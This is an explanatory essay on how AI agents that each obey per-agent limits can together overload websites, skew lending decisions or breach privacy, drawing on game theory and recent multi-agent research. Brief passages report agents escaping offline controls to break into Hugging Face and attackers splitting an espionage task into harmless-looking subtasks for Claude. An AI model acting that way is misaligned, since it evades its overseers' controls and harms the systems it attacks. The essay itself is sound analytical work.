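# When every AI agent obeys its limits and the total still does harm

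## How can every agent obey its rules and the total still do harm?

A limit on an AI agent, such as a cap on the requests it may send or the money it may spend, normally applies to that agent alone, so it doesn't limit what many agents do together. Suppose a website's owner allows each visitor 60 requests a minute, and the servers can answer 6,000 a minute in total. A hundred agents sending requests at the full permitted rate would use all of that capacity. A thousand would send 60,000 a minute, ten times what the servers can handle, and the site would become very slow or go down. If the owner then checked the logs for each visitor, none would be over the limit.

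An agent here is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as sending requests, messages, orders or payments, while a plain chatbot only returns text. An instance is one running copy of a model or agent, and many instances can run at once. A swarm is a group of agents acting in the same environment at the same time, whether or not they coordinate or share an owner, so the thousand visitors are a swarm even if a thousand strangers sent them. A fleet is the part of a swarm that one person or organisation runs. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the fleet and can be held to account for it.

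The owner's rule of 60 a minute is a rate limit, which caps the number of actions in a period of time. It is also a per-agent limit, because anyone can verify it by looking at only one agent. The figure of 6,000 is an aggregate limit, which applies to the combined effect of many agents and cannot be verified by inspecting just one. The per-agent rule protected the servers only while no more than a hundred agents visited at the full rate, and it did not limit how many could.

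### Addition, likeness and influence

Agents with no link to one another can still cause harm together, simply because their actions add up. Households on a reservoir may each draw only their permitted share of water through a dry summer, and the reservoir will still run low if the district has grown since the water company set the shares. The thousand visitors to the website are another example.

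Agents can also do the same thing at the same time, which is called correlation. This can overload a system even when its average load is comfortable. At half-time in a televised football final, for example, many viewers switch on a kettle within the same few minutes, and the electricity grid has to meet a peak well above the day's average. If each of the thousand agents sends its 60 requests in only one minute out of twenty, the site receives 3,000 a minute on average, half its capacity. But if one news item prompts them all to send their requests in the same minute, the site receives 60,000 in that minute.

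Harm can also come from influence, where one agent's action changes what the next one does. Suppose a shop limits customers to two packs of rice each. Most people came for one, but they take two when they see the shelf emptying, and the stock runs out up to twice as fast even though every customer stays within the limit. Software agents can influence each other in this way without exchanging messages. An agent whose request fails may repeat it, and the repeated requests slow the site for other agents, which then start repeating theirs.

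When many agents act alike, it is hard to tell from outside whether they are influencing one another. If a whole population moves within a day, it looks like a bank run, in which each person acts because others have. Graber (2026), in *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety*, points out that a public event that carries many agents past the same threshold looks the same, even if the agents have no effect on one another. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (August 2026), which concerns agents that misbehave, Anderson similarly distinguishes between ideas that spread from agent to agent and a feature of a shared environment that affects many agents at once. The difference affects the choice of remedy, because cutting communication between agents may stop copying but does nothing about a common signal.

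*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) reports simulations of nine language models in which agents were influenced both by the group and by their own bias toward certain positions. Populations of individually aligned agents, meaning that each acted in line with human values when alone, could settle into misaligned states and stay there. The simulations concern the positions agents take, not requests or payments, so they show that group pressure can override good individual conduct, but not how strong the effect is on a server or in a market.

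*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) gives a formal version of this problem. In its model, agents call tools and can send one another numbers. The paper proves that safety is not compositional, meaning that a system can be unsafe even when every agent in it is safe. The proof constructs pairs of agents that are each safe on every input but unsafe together. This rules out a general guarantee, but leaves open how often real agents combine badly. More hopefully, the paper observes that a system of agents is itself a bigger agent, so the results for single agents also apply to it. That is a reason to check the system as a whole, though unfortunately nobody sees the whole system on the open internet.

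### What AI agents change

All of these mechanisms can occur without AI. Agents change the number, speed and similarity of the participants, and many human arrangements depend on all three. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a survey from the Cooperative AI Foundation, note that many social processes work only because there are physical limits on how many humans there are and how much each can do. They give the example of restaurant reservations. A restaurant can take bookings without a deposit because few diners will telephone twenty places to keep their evening open. Any guest may book a table, but an AI assistant could book one at every restaurant in town within minutes, let its user choose later, and cancel the rest.

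Software is cheap to copy, and Hammond and colleagues observe that the cost of training a model can be spread over millions of instances. The capacity to run those instances is also growing fast. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of the research group's findings, includes a November 2026 estimate that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing capacity. The estimate is of how many agents could run, not how many are running.

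Agents with different names and owners may also run on the same few models, because training a leading model is so expensive that few companies do it. Hammond and colleagues expect such agents to share biases, security weaknesses and ways of failing. They add that overlap in training data could make even separate models less varied than their number suggests. Because agents act quickly, people have less time to notice a problem and step in.

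Finally, one party can run a great many agents. Jitterbit (2026), which sells automation software, surveyed businesses that had begun using AI and found an average of 28 agents in each, with 40 expected by the end of the year. The figure is only a rough guide to ordinary company fleets, because a vendor has an interest in such numbers and one deployed agent may run as several instances. According to Graber, OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agent runs in parallel in one internal evaluation in July 2026. Under the website's limit of 60 requests a minute per agent, a fleet of 28 may send 1,680 requests a minute, while a fleet of 10,000 may send 600,000, a hundred times what the servers can answer, without any agent exceeding its limit.

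### Agents that break rules together

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents in an internal test got past the controls that should have kept them offline, coordinated through an improvised message board and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Each agent that took part in the break-in did something forbidden, which a good enough check of that agent alone could have caught. But agents can together overload a website even if each of them would pass every such check.

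In some borderline cases, someone deliberately divides a harmful task among agents. Anderson describes a hacking group, GTG-1002, that had Anthropic's model Claude split an espionage campaign into harmless-looking subtasks and then gave these to other Claude agents. Each subtask could pass inspection. Hammond and colleagues cite an experiment by Jones and others that tested this tactic on generating vulnerable code. Single models succeeded less than 3% of the time, but a capable model with strict safeguards and a weaker one without them succeeded 43% of the time when each was given the part it would do. Checks on single agents fail here too, but the subtasks are steps toward a forbidden goal that someone planned. In the example of the thousand visitors, the harm comes from the quantity, and nobody has to intend it.

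### Where the problem falls in the classification of Hammond and colleagues

Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of multi-agent systems by the agents' objectives and by whether people want the agents to cooperate. Miscoordination is a failure among agents with the same goal. Conflict is a failure to cooperate among agents with different goals. Collusion is cooperation where people wanted competition, as between sellers in a market. The survey also lists seven risk factors that can lead to any of these failures: information asymmetries, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, problems of commitment and trust, emergent agency, and multi-agent security.

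The survey has no separate heading for permitted actions that add up to harm, and covers them under several others. The overloaded website belongs mostly under conflict, which the survey defines broadly as any outcome, among parties with partly different interests, that could be better for someone without being worse for anyone else. If a thousand agents crash a site that could have given each of them six answers a minute, all of them are worse off than they needed to be. The restaurant reservations also appear under conflict, as an example of a social dilemma, where selfish incentives work against the collective good.

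But if one operator runs all thousand agents, the same crash looks more like miscoordination, because the agents share one goal and get in each other's way. The right category depends on who runs the agents, and the website's owner may have no way to find out.

Likeness is easier to place in the survey, which discusses it under network effects, along with homogeneity and correlated failures. The survey covers influence under destabilising dynamics, where its main example of a feedback loop is the 2010 "flash crash" on the US stock market.

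Harm that comes from simply adding up the agents' actions fits least well into existing categories of risk. In their treatment of emergent agency, Hammond and colleagues distinguish emergent behaviour from "mere accumulations", such as a thousand agents each sending 60 requests. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) divides the risks of agents into those that come from a single agent's coupling with its tools, memory and surroundings, and those that come from communication, imitation, strategic influence and coordination among agents. Agents that never interact but fill the same server do not fit comfortably in either group. The closest match in the Hammond survey is its remark that minor harms may be tolerable in isolation but compound in the aggregate, in a way that is not obvious from inspecting one agent.

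Starting from the agents' objectives also makes it awkward to account for harm to someone else. Suppose a thousand agents each send one polite, useful-looking report to a volunteer who maintains a piece of free software. Every agent may have done what its operator asked, and none got in another's way, so the result counts as conflict only if the volunteer is one of the players.

### The sceptical view

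An economist might see this as a familiar problem, an externality, which is a harm that an action does to others and that the party behind the action does not bear. Textbook cases, such as smoke from a factory or too many cattle on a common pasture, have the same structure as the website. Hammond and colleagues concede that social dilemmas are not a modern problem. Graber describes the search for rules under which bad collective outcomes are not equilibria (stable results of each participant's own choices) as "an old question in game theory wearing new clothes". On this view, the mistake was to limit each agent when adding agents costs almost nothing, and the remedies are old as well. The owner of the website should charge for load, or set a quota for the total and divide it among operators.

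Graber's work gives the sceptic some technical support, because it suggests that one can change the environment without first understanding the agents. Under its main theorem, if one feature of the environment has a particular value, no agent in the model takes the harmful action, whatever the values of the agents' parameters. Graber offers this single worked example as evidence that the method is feasible, not that it generally succeeds.

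The sceptic is right that there is nothing new about harm that simply adds up. Many agents can overuse a shared resource just as many cattle can overgraze a shared pasture, and because agents are easy to copy, the harm mainly happens sooner. An argument that agents pose a new problem would have to depend on how similar they are and how they influence each other, and especially on combined effects that nobody could predict from the agents and their instructions.

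*Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a society of agents is a distinct object of study, because agents that each pursue their own objective competently may still produce inefficient, biased or unstable results together. But it sets a demanding standard for what counts as such a society. It treats trading algorithms that rigidly execute fixed strategies as a society of firms, not of agents, because any collective pattern follows from human design choices. It also holds that scale without sustained interaction does not produce complexity, and that no AI agent society in the full sense exists yet. By that standard, a thousand agents that fetch pages as instructed remain a matter for ordinary economics, with their operators as the actors.

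The problem is more than an externality, then, only if agents choose courses of action that their operators neither picked nor could foresee, and those choices depend on what other agents are doing. Charging operators would then be less effective, because they could not tell in advance what they would be paying for. A sceptic could fairly reply that an operator unable to predict its fleet can still run a smaller one, but charges and quotas work only if the fleet's operator can be identified. One party can escape them by posing as thousands of independent visitors, which is called a Sybil attack, however predictable its agents are.

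## When do limits on single agents add up to a safe total?

Limits on single agents add up to a safe total when a known rule relates those limits to the total and the rule's assumptions hold. For caps on requests or spending, the rule is addition. If n agents may each use at most L, together they may use up to nL. A system with capacity C is therefore safe, whatever the agents do within their limits, only if nL is at most C.

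The website that can answer 6,000 requests a minute can safely allow 100 agents 60 requests a minute each, but with 1,000 agents the owner has to cut the limit to 6. If one more agent arrives, the owner must either turn it away or cut everyone's share again. Somebody therefore has to count the agents, as in a company whose purchasing agents each have a spending cap.

Fixed shares also waste capacity. If only 50 of the 1,000 agents are active, together they can send only 300 requests a minute, and they wait while 95% of the capacity sits idle. The owner accepts this waste in every quiet minute to protect against all 1,000 agents being busy at once, which may never happen.

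For the limits to add up to a safe total, they must also be set in a unit that reflects the real load. If one search takes the server as much work as fifty ordinary pages, a cap that counts a search and a page as one request each does not limit the work.

### Small risks in a large fleet

Risks add up in a similar way. Suppose each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance per day of making a serious error, such as deleting a customer's records. Someone who runs one agent would wait about 27 years on average for the first error. In a fleet of 10,000 agents that err independently, the chance of at least one serious error on a given day is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%, even though every agent meets its own standard.

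An operator can also set a risk budget for the whole fleet and divide it among the agents. The chance of at least one error is never more than the sum of the agents' separate chances, whether or not the agents are independent. The operator can therefore keep the fleet's daily chance of an error to at most 1 in 10,000 by holding each of the 10,000 agents to 1 in 100 million. But showing with 95% confidence that an agent meets that limit would take about 300 million error-free days of operation.

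The average number of errors in this fleet is also one a day whether or not the agents err independently. But if all 10,000 agents always err on the same days, the fleet makes 10,000 errors on one day in 10,000 and none on the others. A company that can repair one deleted record each morning might not survive losing 10,000 at once.

### What correlation does to the total

The website's owner might decide to keep the limit at 60 and rely on the agents not all being active at once. Suppose again that each of the 1,000 agents is active in one minute out of twenty. On average 50 are active and send 3,000 requests, and the servers can cope with up to 100 active agents. Whether this is safe depends on how far the number of active agents strays from its average. If each agent is active with probability p, and r is the correlation between any two of them, the variance of that number is

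np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)r].

The correlation r is 0 if the agents are independent and 1 if they are always active in the same minutes. The formula adds each agent's own variance, p(1 − p), to a term for every pair of agents. Since the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of agents, the pair terms make up most of the variance in a large swarm, even if the correlation is weak.

With n = 1,000, p = 0.05 and r = 0, an average of 50 agents are active each minute, and the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is about 7. The probability that more than 100 are active in a given minute is below one in a billion, because that is more than seven standard deviations above the average. With r = 0.1, the average is still 50, but the standard deviation rises to about 69. Under the beta-binomial distribution, a common model for correlated yes-or-no events, more than 100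 agents are then active in about one minute out of six. Even r = 0.01 more than triples the standard deviation compared with r = 0.

Adding more agents doesn't smooth out these swings if the agents' activity is correlated. Among a million independent agents, the standard deviation of the total is less than half a percent of the average, which is why electricity and telephone companies can plan for many small customers. With r = 0.1, the standard deviation stays at about 138% of the average however many agents there are. You can't tell the two cases apart from any one agent's log, because in both the agent is active one minute in twenty.

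### How often different models make the same errors

Most measurements of correlation between models record whether they get the same questions wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and more answer choices on most questions, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. The benchmark *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

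Copies of one model vote even more alike than different models do. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 accept-or-reject votes from 28 models on tasks such as fact checking and code review. When one model answered the same question several times with some randomness, the median correlation between its runs was 1.00 and the mean was 0.84. The correlation between open models from different families was about 0.6. These are "latent" correlations, which are between hidden scores assumed to lie behind the votes, and they are usually higher than the r in the variance formula.

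Copies of a model can make similar errors without influencing one another. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models estimated quantities, and errors on the main data set correlated at about 0.91 between copies of the same model and 0.59 between different models. But once the average error on each question in each run was removed, the correlation between copies was close to zero. The shared question had led the copies to err in the same direction, much as a news item might lead a thousand agents to visit the same website.

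Buying models from several companies may not help much. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied models that judge which of two answers is better. Three leading models from different companies, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were each right more than 90% of the time on one test, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. Across all six leading models in the study, errors were about as correlated between companies (0.42) as among three Google models (0.40). The leading models' errors were much less correlated with those of small open models (0.07), but the small models were also wrong much more often.

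Studies disagree on how much sharing a developer leads models to make the same errors. Kim and colleagues found that having the same developer or the same base architecture each raised agreement on errors by about seven percentage points on the larger leaderboard. Li and Hai found no clear effect of model family after allowing for ability. The effect may be real but too small to show in a sample of 28 models. Studies agree more closely that greater accuracy doesn't make models' errors more independent. Kim and colleagues found more shared errors among more accurate models, and Hossain and colleagues found the same among leading models on one of their two tests.

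The bracket in the variance formula can also be used to estimate how many independent agents would be as good a safeguard as a group of correlated ones. Hossain and colleagues divided the number of judges by it. Their main group had ten judges with an average correlation of 0.21, which gives 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5 independent judges. At that correlation, even a much larger group would be equivalent to no more than about five independent judges. In the Colombian benchmark, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84% of the time, while the best single model was right 90% of the time.

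An average correlation between pairs still doesn't determine how often all the agents fail together. Suppose three agents each fail on half of all days, and each pair fails together on a quarter of days, as if they were independent. All three might still fail together on a quarter of days or on none, depending on how the pairs overlap. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found that all 67 models in the study got the same 17 of 330 maths problems wrong. That is 5.2%, more than twice the 2.3% predicted by a standard statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 8%.

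AI models' forecasting errors seem to be more alike than people's, though the comparison is uncertain. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, while earlier work found 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Part of the models' correlation may come from the questions, since a surprising outcome makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

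None of these figures can serve directly as r in the website calculation, because they describe errors by models that all received the same question, whereas agents in a fleet often work on different tasks at different times. The agents' errors should be less correlated on an ordinary day and more correlated when one input reaches all of them, such as a news item, a software update or a malicious web page. Kim and colleagues simulated a hiring market that resembles this shared-input case. Twenty firms used randomly chosen models to rank the same applicants for the same job, and each interviewed its top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, against 0.3% if the rankings had been random and independent. Some of these rejections are appropriate, because an applicant who doesn't fit the job should rank low everywhere. But if the models share a mistake that ranks a suitable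 applicant low, every firm can turn that person away.

### Differential privacy, a limit with a known rule of addition

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much a published statistic can reveal about any one person. The US standards agency, NIST, says that large technology companies and the US Census Bureau have used it successfully. Mathematicians have worked out in detail what happens when many of these limits combine, which is unusual for limits on single actions.

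Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, gives the example of an employer that can see how many of its staff are receiving cancer treatment. The count alone identifies nobody, but if it rises by one on the day a new employee joins, the employer can guess that the new employee is a patient. Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to each count, so that the difference between two counts is too noisy to reveal one person.

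An analysis is ε-differentially private if, for any two databases that differ in one person's record, the probability of any set of results on one is at most e^ε times its probability on the other. With ε = 0.1, one person's record can change the probability of a result by a factor of at most about 1.105. A looser version of the definition adds a tiny probability, δ, to this limit to allow for very rare results that reveal more.

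Suppose 100 agents each put one question to the same medical database, and each answer satisfies ε = 0.1. The noise in each answer is independent, so the probabilities multiply and the exponents add. This rule, called basic composition, gives ε = 10 for the 100 answers together. The permitted factor is then e^10, or about 22,000, which is hardly any protection, even though each query was private on its own.

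That total is an upper bound, and Steinke shows that it cannot be lower if it has to cover every possible result. But in the example that reaches it, the noise in all 100 answers has to fall on the same side, which has a probability of less than 1 in 10^30. Advanced composition sets such rare cases aside. Murtagh and Vadhan (2015), in *The Complexity of Computing the Optimal Composition of Differential Privacy*, give the bound for k queries as

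ε_total = ε√(2k ln(1/δ′)) + kε(e^ε − 1),

where δ′ is the extra probability that the user is willing to allow. With k = 100, ε = 0.1 and δ′ = 1 in 100,000, the first term is about 4.80 and the second about 1.05, so the total is 5.85 where basic composition gives 10. The permitted factor falls from about 22,000 to about 350. With these settings, the advanced bound is the better one only from the 29th query onward.

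The best possible bound is a further 30 to 40% lower when all queries have the same ε. Murtagh and Vadhan prove that computing it exactly is #P-complete when the values of ε differ, so there is almost certainly no fast exact method, but they also give a fast approximation that can be as accurate as the user likes. The bounds hold even if someone chooses each query after seeing the earlier answers, as an agent would.

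Steinke points out that organisations holding data on the same people don't need to coordinate for their combined releases to remain differentially private. But each release weakens the guarantee, so keeping the total at a chosen level requires counting queries and dividing a budget among them. With a total of ε = 1 under basic composition, each of 100 agents gets 0.01, and its answers contain ten times as much noise as they would at 0.1. As with the website's fixed shares, each agent gets less so that the total is safe.

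The theorem also assumes that the noise is independent. If two copies of an agent released the two staff counts with the same random noise, for instance because they started from the same random seed, subtracting one count from the other would remove the noise. Each release would pass a privacy check on its own, but together they would reveal the patient.

### Rules that don't add up to anything

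Some rules for single agents concern a different property from the one that matters in total. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026), a paper from the Spanish bank Santander's AI Lab, gives an example from lending. Two groups of applicants are equally creditworthy, but people in one group have short credit histories, so the bank's estimates of their creditworthiness are less certain. Each agent estimates an applicant's creditworthiness, subtracts a penalty for uncertainty, and approves anyone whose score is above a threshold. An agent passes its check if it gives applicants with the same score the same decision.

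Every agent passes this check on every decision. But the penalty lowers the scores of people with short histories, so the agents approve fewer of them. If the bank also limits how much approval rates may differ between the groups, the agents can together break that limit without failing any checks. This proves the paper's Proposition 1, that in some systems every component always passes its local check while the population violates a collective constraint.

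De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues call the result "deliberately modest". It shows that such systems exist, but not how common they are. It shows even less about swarms, because a single agent using this rule would produce the same gap. The check tests for consistency, but the bank cares about approval rates. Checking each agent's approval rates would have caught the gap.

Even that check can fail when there are several agents. Suppose one agent approves 80% of applicants from either group and another approves 20% from either group, so neither shows a gap. If the first agent handles 80% of one group and 20% of the other, and the second agent handles the rest, the bank approves 68% of the first group and 32% of the second. This gap depends on which applicants go to which agent, so testing each agent's decisions separately would not reveal it.

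The paper also simulates 200 lending components over 400 steps. The gap in approval rates grew from 0.05 to 0.41, about eight times the chosen limit, even though every local check passed. When the simulated bank monitored the total gap and restricted the most cautious components, the gap stayed at 0.052. The components were simple formulas, not language models, and they became more cautious over time because the simulation's rules made them. The monitor also measured the gap directly and without delay. The simulation therefore illustrates the mechanism, but the size of the effect is weak evidence about real banks.

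More useful in practice is the paper's list of six ways in which local controls can fail to add up:

- Outcome: each agent has a property that the total lacks, as with the approval rates.
- Interaction: agents change their strategies in response to one another, for example by colluding.
- Shared environment: agents that don't coordinate all react to the same signal.
- Information: agents affect one another through shared memory, messages or stored data.
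- Permissions: actions that are each authorised combine into a chain that nobody authorised.
- Accountability: no agent or owner can explain or answer for the joint result.

The types overlap, and the lending simulation belongs to both the first and the third, but distinguishing them is useful because they need different remedies. For example, monitoring the total would reveal a gap in approval rates but wouldn't establish who is accountable for it.

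*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two agents can together reach a forbidden capability that neither can reach alone. Three capabilities are enough for this to happen, if each agent holds one and the forbidden third requires both. People have already exploited this by splitting harmful tasks into parts that look harmless.

### Agents that follow the majority

When agents influence one another, testing each agent alone may measure the wrong thing. The simulations in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* show how this can happen. Each simulation used a group of agents, normally 50, that ran on the same model and chose between two opposing opinions. The 100 pairs of opinions ranged from open or closed borders to pizza or pasta. At each step, the program picked one agent at random, showed it the current opinions of all the others, and asked which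 opinion it supported. The agents had no memory of earlier steps.

One formula fitted almost all of the results. If m is the share of agents that support opinion A minus the share that support B, the probability that an agent chooses A is

P(m) = ½(1 + tanh[β(m + h)]).

Here h is the model's own leaning and β is how strongly it follows the majority. The tanh function rises from −1 to 1, so a large majority makes the choice almost certain. If β is above 1 and the leaning is weak enough, the group has two stable states, and one of them goes against the leaning. A group that starts near that state can stay there. At β = 2, there are two stable states when h is between about −0.27 and 0.27.

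More than 60% of the opinion pairs fell in this region for Google's open model Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for a Gemini model and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. On a question about gender classification, Gemma agents that started evenly divided always settled on the same view. When 45 of the 50 agents started with the opposite view, the group kept it in almost every run. The group came to favour renewable energy over fossil fuels regardless of how opinion was split at the start.

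In one test, the researchers added 35 stubborn agents, which never changed their opinion, to a group of 50. The 50 kept their new opinion after the stubborn agents were removed. For some pairs, stubborn agents numbering less than a tenth of the group were enough. The formula kept the same shape under five different prompts and in groups of 20 to 500, although a change of wording could move a pair into or out of the region with two stable states.

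"Aligned" has a narrow meaning in this study. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) points out that work on opinion dynamics counts an agent as aligned when it follows its own default position. A group that prefers pizza but chooses pasta is misaligned in this sense, though nobody is worse off. The result matters for safety only where the default is the safe choice, for example when agents that would refuse a request if acting alone accept it because the others have.

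The study's results may also help with testing, because both β and h describe how one agent responds to a list of opinions, and a tester can make up such a list. Measuring one agent's responses to invented majorities of different sizes could therefore predict what a group of its copies will do, as long as every agent sees all the others' opinions. This rule for predicting the group from its members isn't a sum, and asking each agent for its opinion in private would not reveal it. Such a test would be harder to build where agents influence each other through prices, as when banks that sell assets to stay within their own limits push other banks into selling too.

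### Which limits survive aggregation

In the table, n is the number of agents and k the number of queries.

| Limit on each agent | What follows for the total | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| At most L units of a shared resource | At most nL units | Someone controls n, and the units reflect the real load |
| At most a chance p of serious error | At most a chance np of one or more errors | Someone controls n, and p still holds when the agents work together |
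| Active only a small part of the time | Peaks stay close to the average | The swarm is large and its agents are almost independent |
| Each query is ε-differentially private | At most kε, or less with a small allowance for rare results | The noise is independent, and someone counts the queries |
| Same score, same decision | Nothing about approval rates across groups | Someone has to monitor the combined outcomes |
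| No forbidden capability of its own | Nothing about what agents can do together | Someone has to check the combination |
| Takes the safe position when asked alone | Nothing without a measure of conformity | A tester has measured β and h, and the agents see one another as they do in the model |

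## What happens when many agents share one limited resource?

When nobody counts the agents sharing a resource or divides its capacity among them, the load depends on what each agent chooses, and each agent chooses based on what it expects the others to do. Economists and computer scientists studied this situation for decades with drivers, herders and fishing crews before anyone studied it with AI agents. They worked out how bad the result can get when everyone acts sensibly in their own interest, and what it takes to do better.

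### Congestion games and Braess's paradox

The economist Robert Rosenthal defined congestion games in 1973. Each player chooses which resources to use, such as roads or servers, and the delay on each resource depends only on how many players use it. An equilibrium is a state in which no player can save time by changing only their own choice.

Rosenthal proved that every congestion game has at least one equilibrium. For each resource, imagine that its users arrived one after another, and add up the delay each would have met on arrival. When one player switches to a quicker option, the sum over all resources falls by exactly the time that player saves. The players can be arranged in only so many ways, so the sum can't fall forever, and players who switch one at a time must eventually reach an equilibrium. But if a thousand agents all leave a busy server for an idle one at the same moment, they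 may only move the queue, and they can keep doing so indefinitely.

An equilibrium can also be bad for everyone in it. In 1968 the mathematician Dietrich Braess showed that adding a road to a network can make every trip longer. In a common version, 4,000 drivers share a start and a destination and choose between two routes. One route is a narrow road to town A, which takes T/100 minutes when T drivers use it, then a motorway that always takes 45 minutes. The other is a 45-minute motorway to town B, then a narrow road that also takes T/100 minutes. The drivers split evenly, so every trip takes 2,000/100 + 45 = 65 minutes.

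Suppose a new link from A to B takes no time. The first driver to use it takes both narrow roads, skips both motorways and arrives in 40 minutes, so others follow. Even with all 4,000 drivers on it, a narrow road takes 40 minutes, still less than the motorway's 45. Everyone therefore ends up on both narrow roads, and the trip takes 80 minutes. A driver who went back to one of the old routes would need 85. They would all be better off if they agreed to ignore the link, but each would then be tempted to use it.

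### The price of anarchy

The price of anarchy measures how much is lost when nobody coordinates. It is the total delay in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest total a planner could achieve. In Braess's example, a planner would send 500 drivers over the new link and 1,750 along each of the old routes, for an average trip of about 64.7 minutes. The price of anarchy is therefore 80/64.7, or about 1.24.

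In 2002 the computer scientists Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved that when drivers each choose their own fastest route, the average trip takes at most 4/3 as long as it would under the best possible plan. This holds on any network where each road's delay is a constant plus a multiple of its traffic, and each driver is a negligible part of the total. Two roads are enough to reach the bound. Suppose one road always takes 60 minutes, and the other takes 60 minutes multiplied by the share of drivers who use it. The second road is never slower, so everyone takes it and spends 60 minutes. If a planner split the drivers evenly, the average trip would take 45 minutes.

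Both conditions can fail when the users are software agents. When there are only a few equal players, each a noticeable part of the load, the bound rises from 4/3 to 5/2. Steeper delays also raise it. If the delay on the second road grew with the tenth power of its share of drivers, the price of anarchy would be about 3.5, and it grows without limit as the curve gets steeper. Queuing delays on a server rise steeply near full capacity, so the owner of a busy website can't rely on the 4/3 bound.

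Roughgarden and Tardos also proved that, whenever delay rises with traffic, the total delay without coordination is never more than the lowest total a planner could achieve with twice as many users. Extra capacity can therefore make up for a lack of coordination, but only if the number of users stays the same, which it may not when the users are agents that are easy to copy.

### Charging for delay

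Charging drivers can also achieve the planner's total. The economist Arthur Pigou argued in 1920 that people should pay for the harm their actions do to others. On a narrow road with T drivers, one more driver adds 1/100 of a minute to each of the other trips, so the right charge is the equivalent of T/100 minutes. If 2,250 drivers use each narrow road, the trip along it takes 22.5 minutes and the charge is worth another 22.5, which adds up to the motorway's 45 minutes. No driver can then gain by switching routes, and exactly 500 drivers use the link, as in the planner's solution.

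The drivers may still object, because each now bears the equivalent of 90 minutes in time and money, compared with 80 minutes of time before the charge. On average, the money accounts for about 25 of those 90 minutes, so the drivers are better off only if they get it back in some form.

Whoever sets the charge has to know the current load, how much one more user would slow the others down, and how much a minute is worth to them. The value of a minute is hard to find out because it varies between agents. An agent updating a price list overnight can wait, but one trying to book the last seat on a flight can't. But whoever sets the charge doesn't need to know what any agent is trying to do. If they collect payment before answering each request, they don't need to know who sent the agent either, since posing as a thousand visitors doesn't make a request cheaper.

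An operator that runs half of the agents on a server already suffers when they slow each other down, so it should pay only for the delay they cause to other operators' agents. Charging it correctly requires knowing who runs each agent.

### Hardin's pasture and Ostrom's villages

Unlike a traffic jam, which clears by the next morning, an overfished lake may not recover. The lake is a common-pool resource, meaning that it has many users, regenerates over time, and is hard to keep people away from. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) applies the economics of such resources to AI agents that draw on a common energy supply.

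"The Tragedy of the Commons" (1968), by the ecologist Garrett Hardin, is the best-known account of how shared resources fail. A herder who adds an animal to a shared pasture keeps all the income from it but bears only part of the damage. Suppose one of ten herders adds an animal that earns its owner 1 unit and does 2 units of damage to the pasture. The owner's share of the damage is 0.2, so the owner gains 0.8 while the group as a whole loses 1. Every herder has the same reason to add animals, and they keep adding them until the pasture is bare. Hardin concluded that a commons needs either private owners or enforced rules.

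Agents that share a limited resource don't necessarily ruin it, even in theory. As *Draining the Energy Commons* notes, Dutta and Sundaram showed in 1993 that users who each choose for themselves can fall short of the best total without exhausting the resource. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom described real cases in *Governing the Commons* (1990). In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 let each household send only as many cows to the shared alpine meadow as it could feed through the winter. Fishers in Alanya, Turkey, drew lots for fishing spots and then rotated through them, so that everyone got a turn at the best ones. Ostrom also described communities that failed, so her evidence shows only that ruin can be avoided.

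From the cases that lasted, Ostrom drew eight conditions. A swarm of strangers' agents on a public website meets few of them.

| Ostrom's condition | On a public website |
|---|---|
| Clear limits on who may use the resource | Not met: anyone can send an agent |
| Rules that suit local conditions | Can be met: the owner can adjust limits to the servers' load |
| Users help to make the rules | Not met: the agents' operators have no common forum |
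| Monitors who answer to the users | Partly met: the owner sees the requests, but often not who is behind them |
| Penalties that start small and grow | Hardly met: a blocked agent can return under another name |
| Cheap ways to settle disputes | Not met: the operators usually don't know of one another |
| Freedom to organise | Mostly met, but of little use to strangers |
| Several layers of organisation for large systems | Partly met: hosting companies and networks have rules of their own |

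One company's fleet can do much better because the company knows which agents are its own, sees what they do, and can switch off any that take too much. Törbel likewise knew its households and could count their cows.

### Seven small models and a fixed capacity

Experiments on AI agents have often used a version of the El Farol bar problem, named after a bar in Santa Fe, New Mexico. An evening there is pleasant only if the bar isn't too full, and everyone has to decide whether to go without knowing what the others will do. If everyone expects an empty bar, everyone goes, and the forecast turns out wrong. *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (2026) explains that in a simplified version, agents that all predict the same way either fall into regular cycles or waste capacity.

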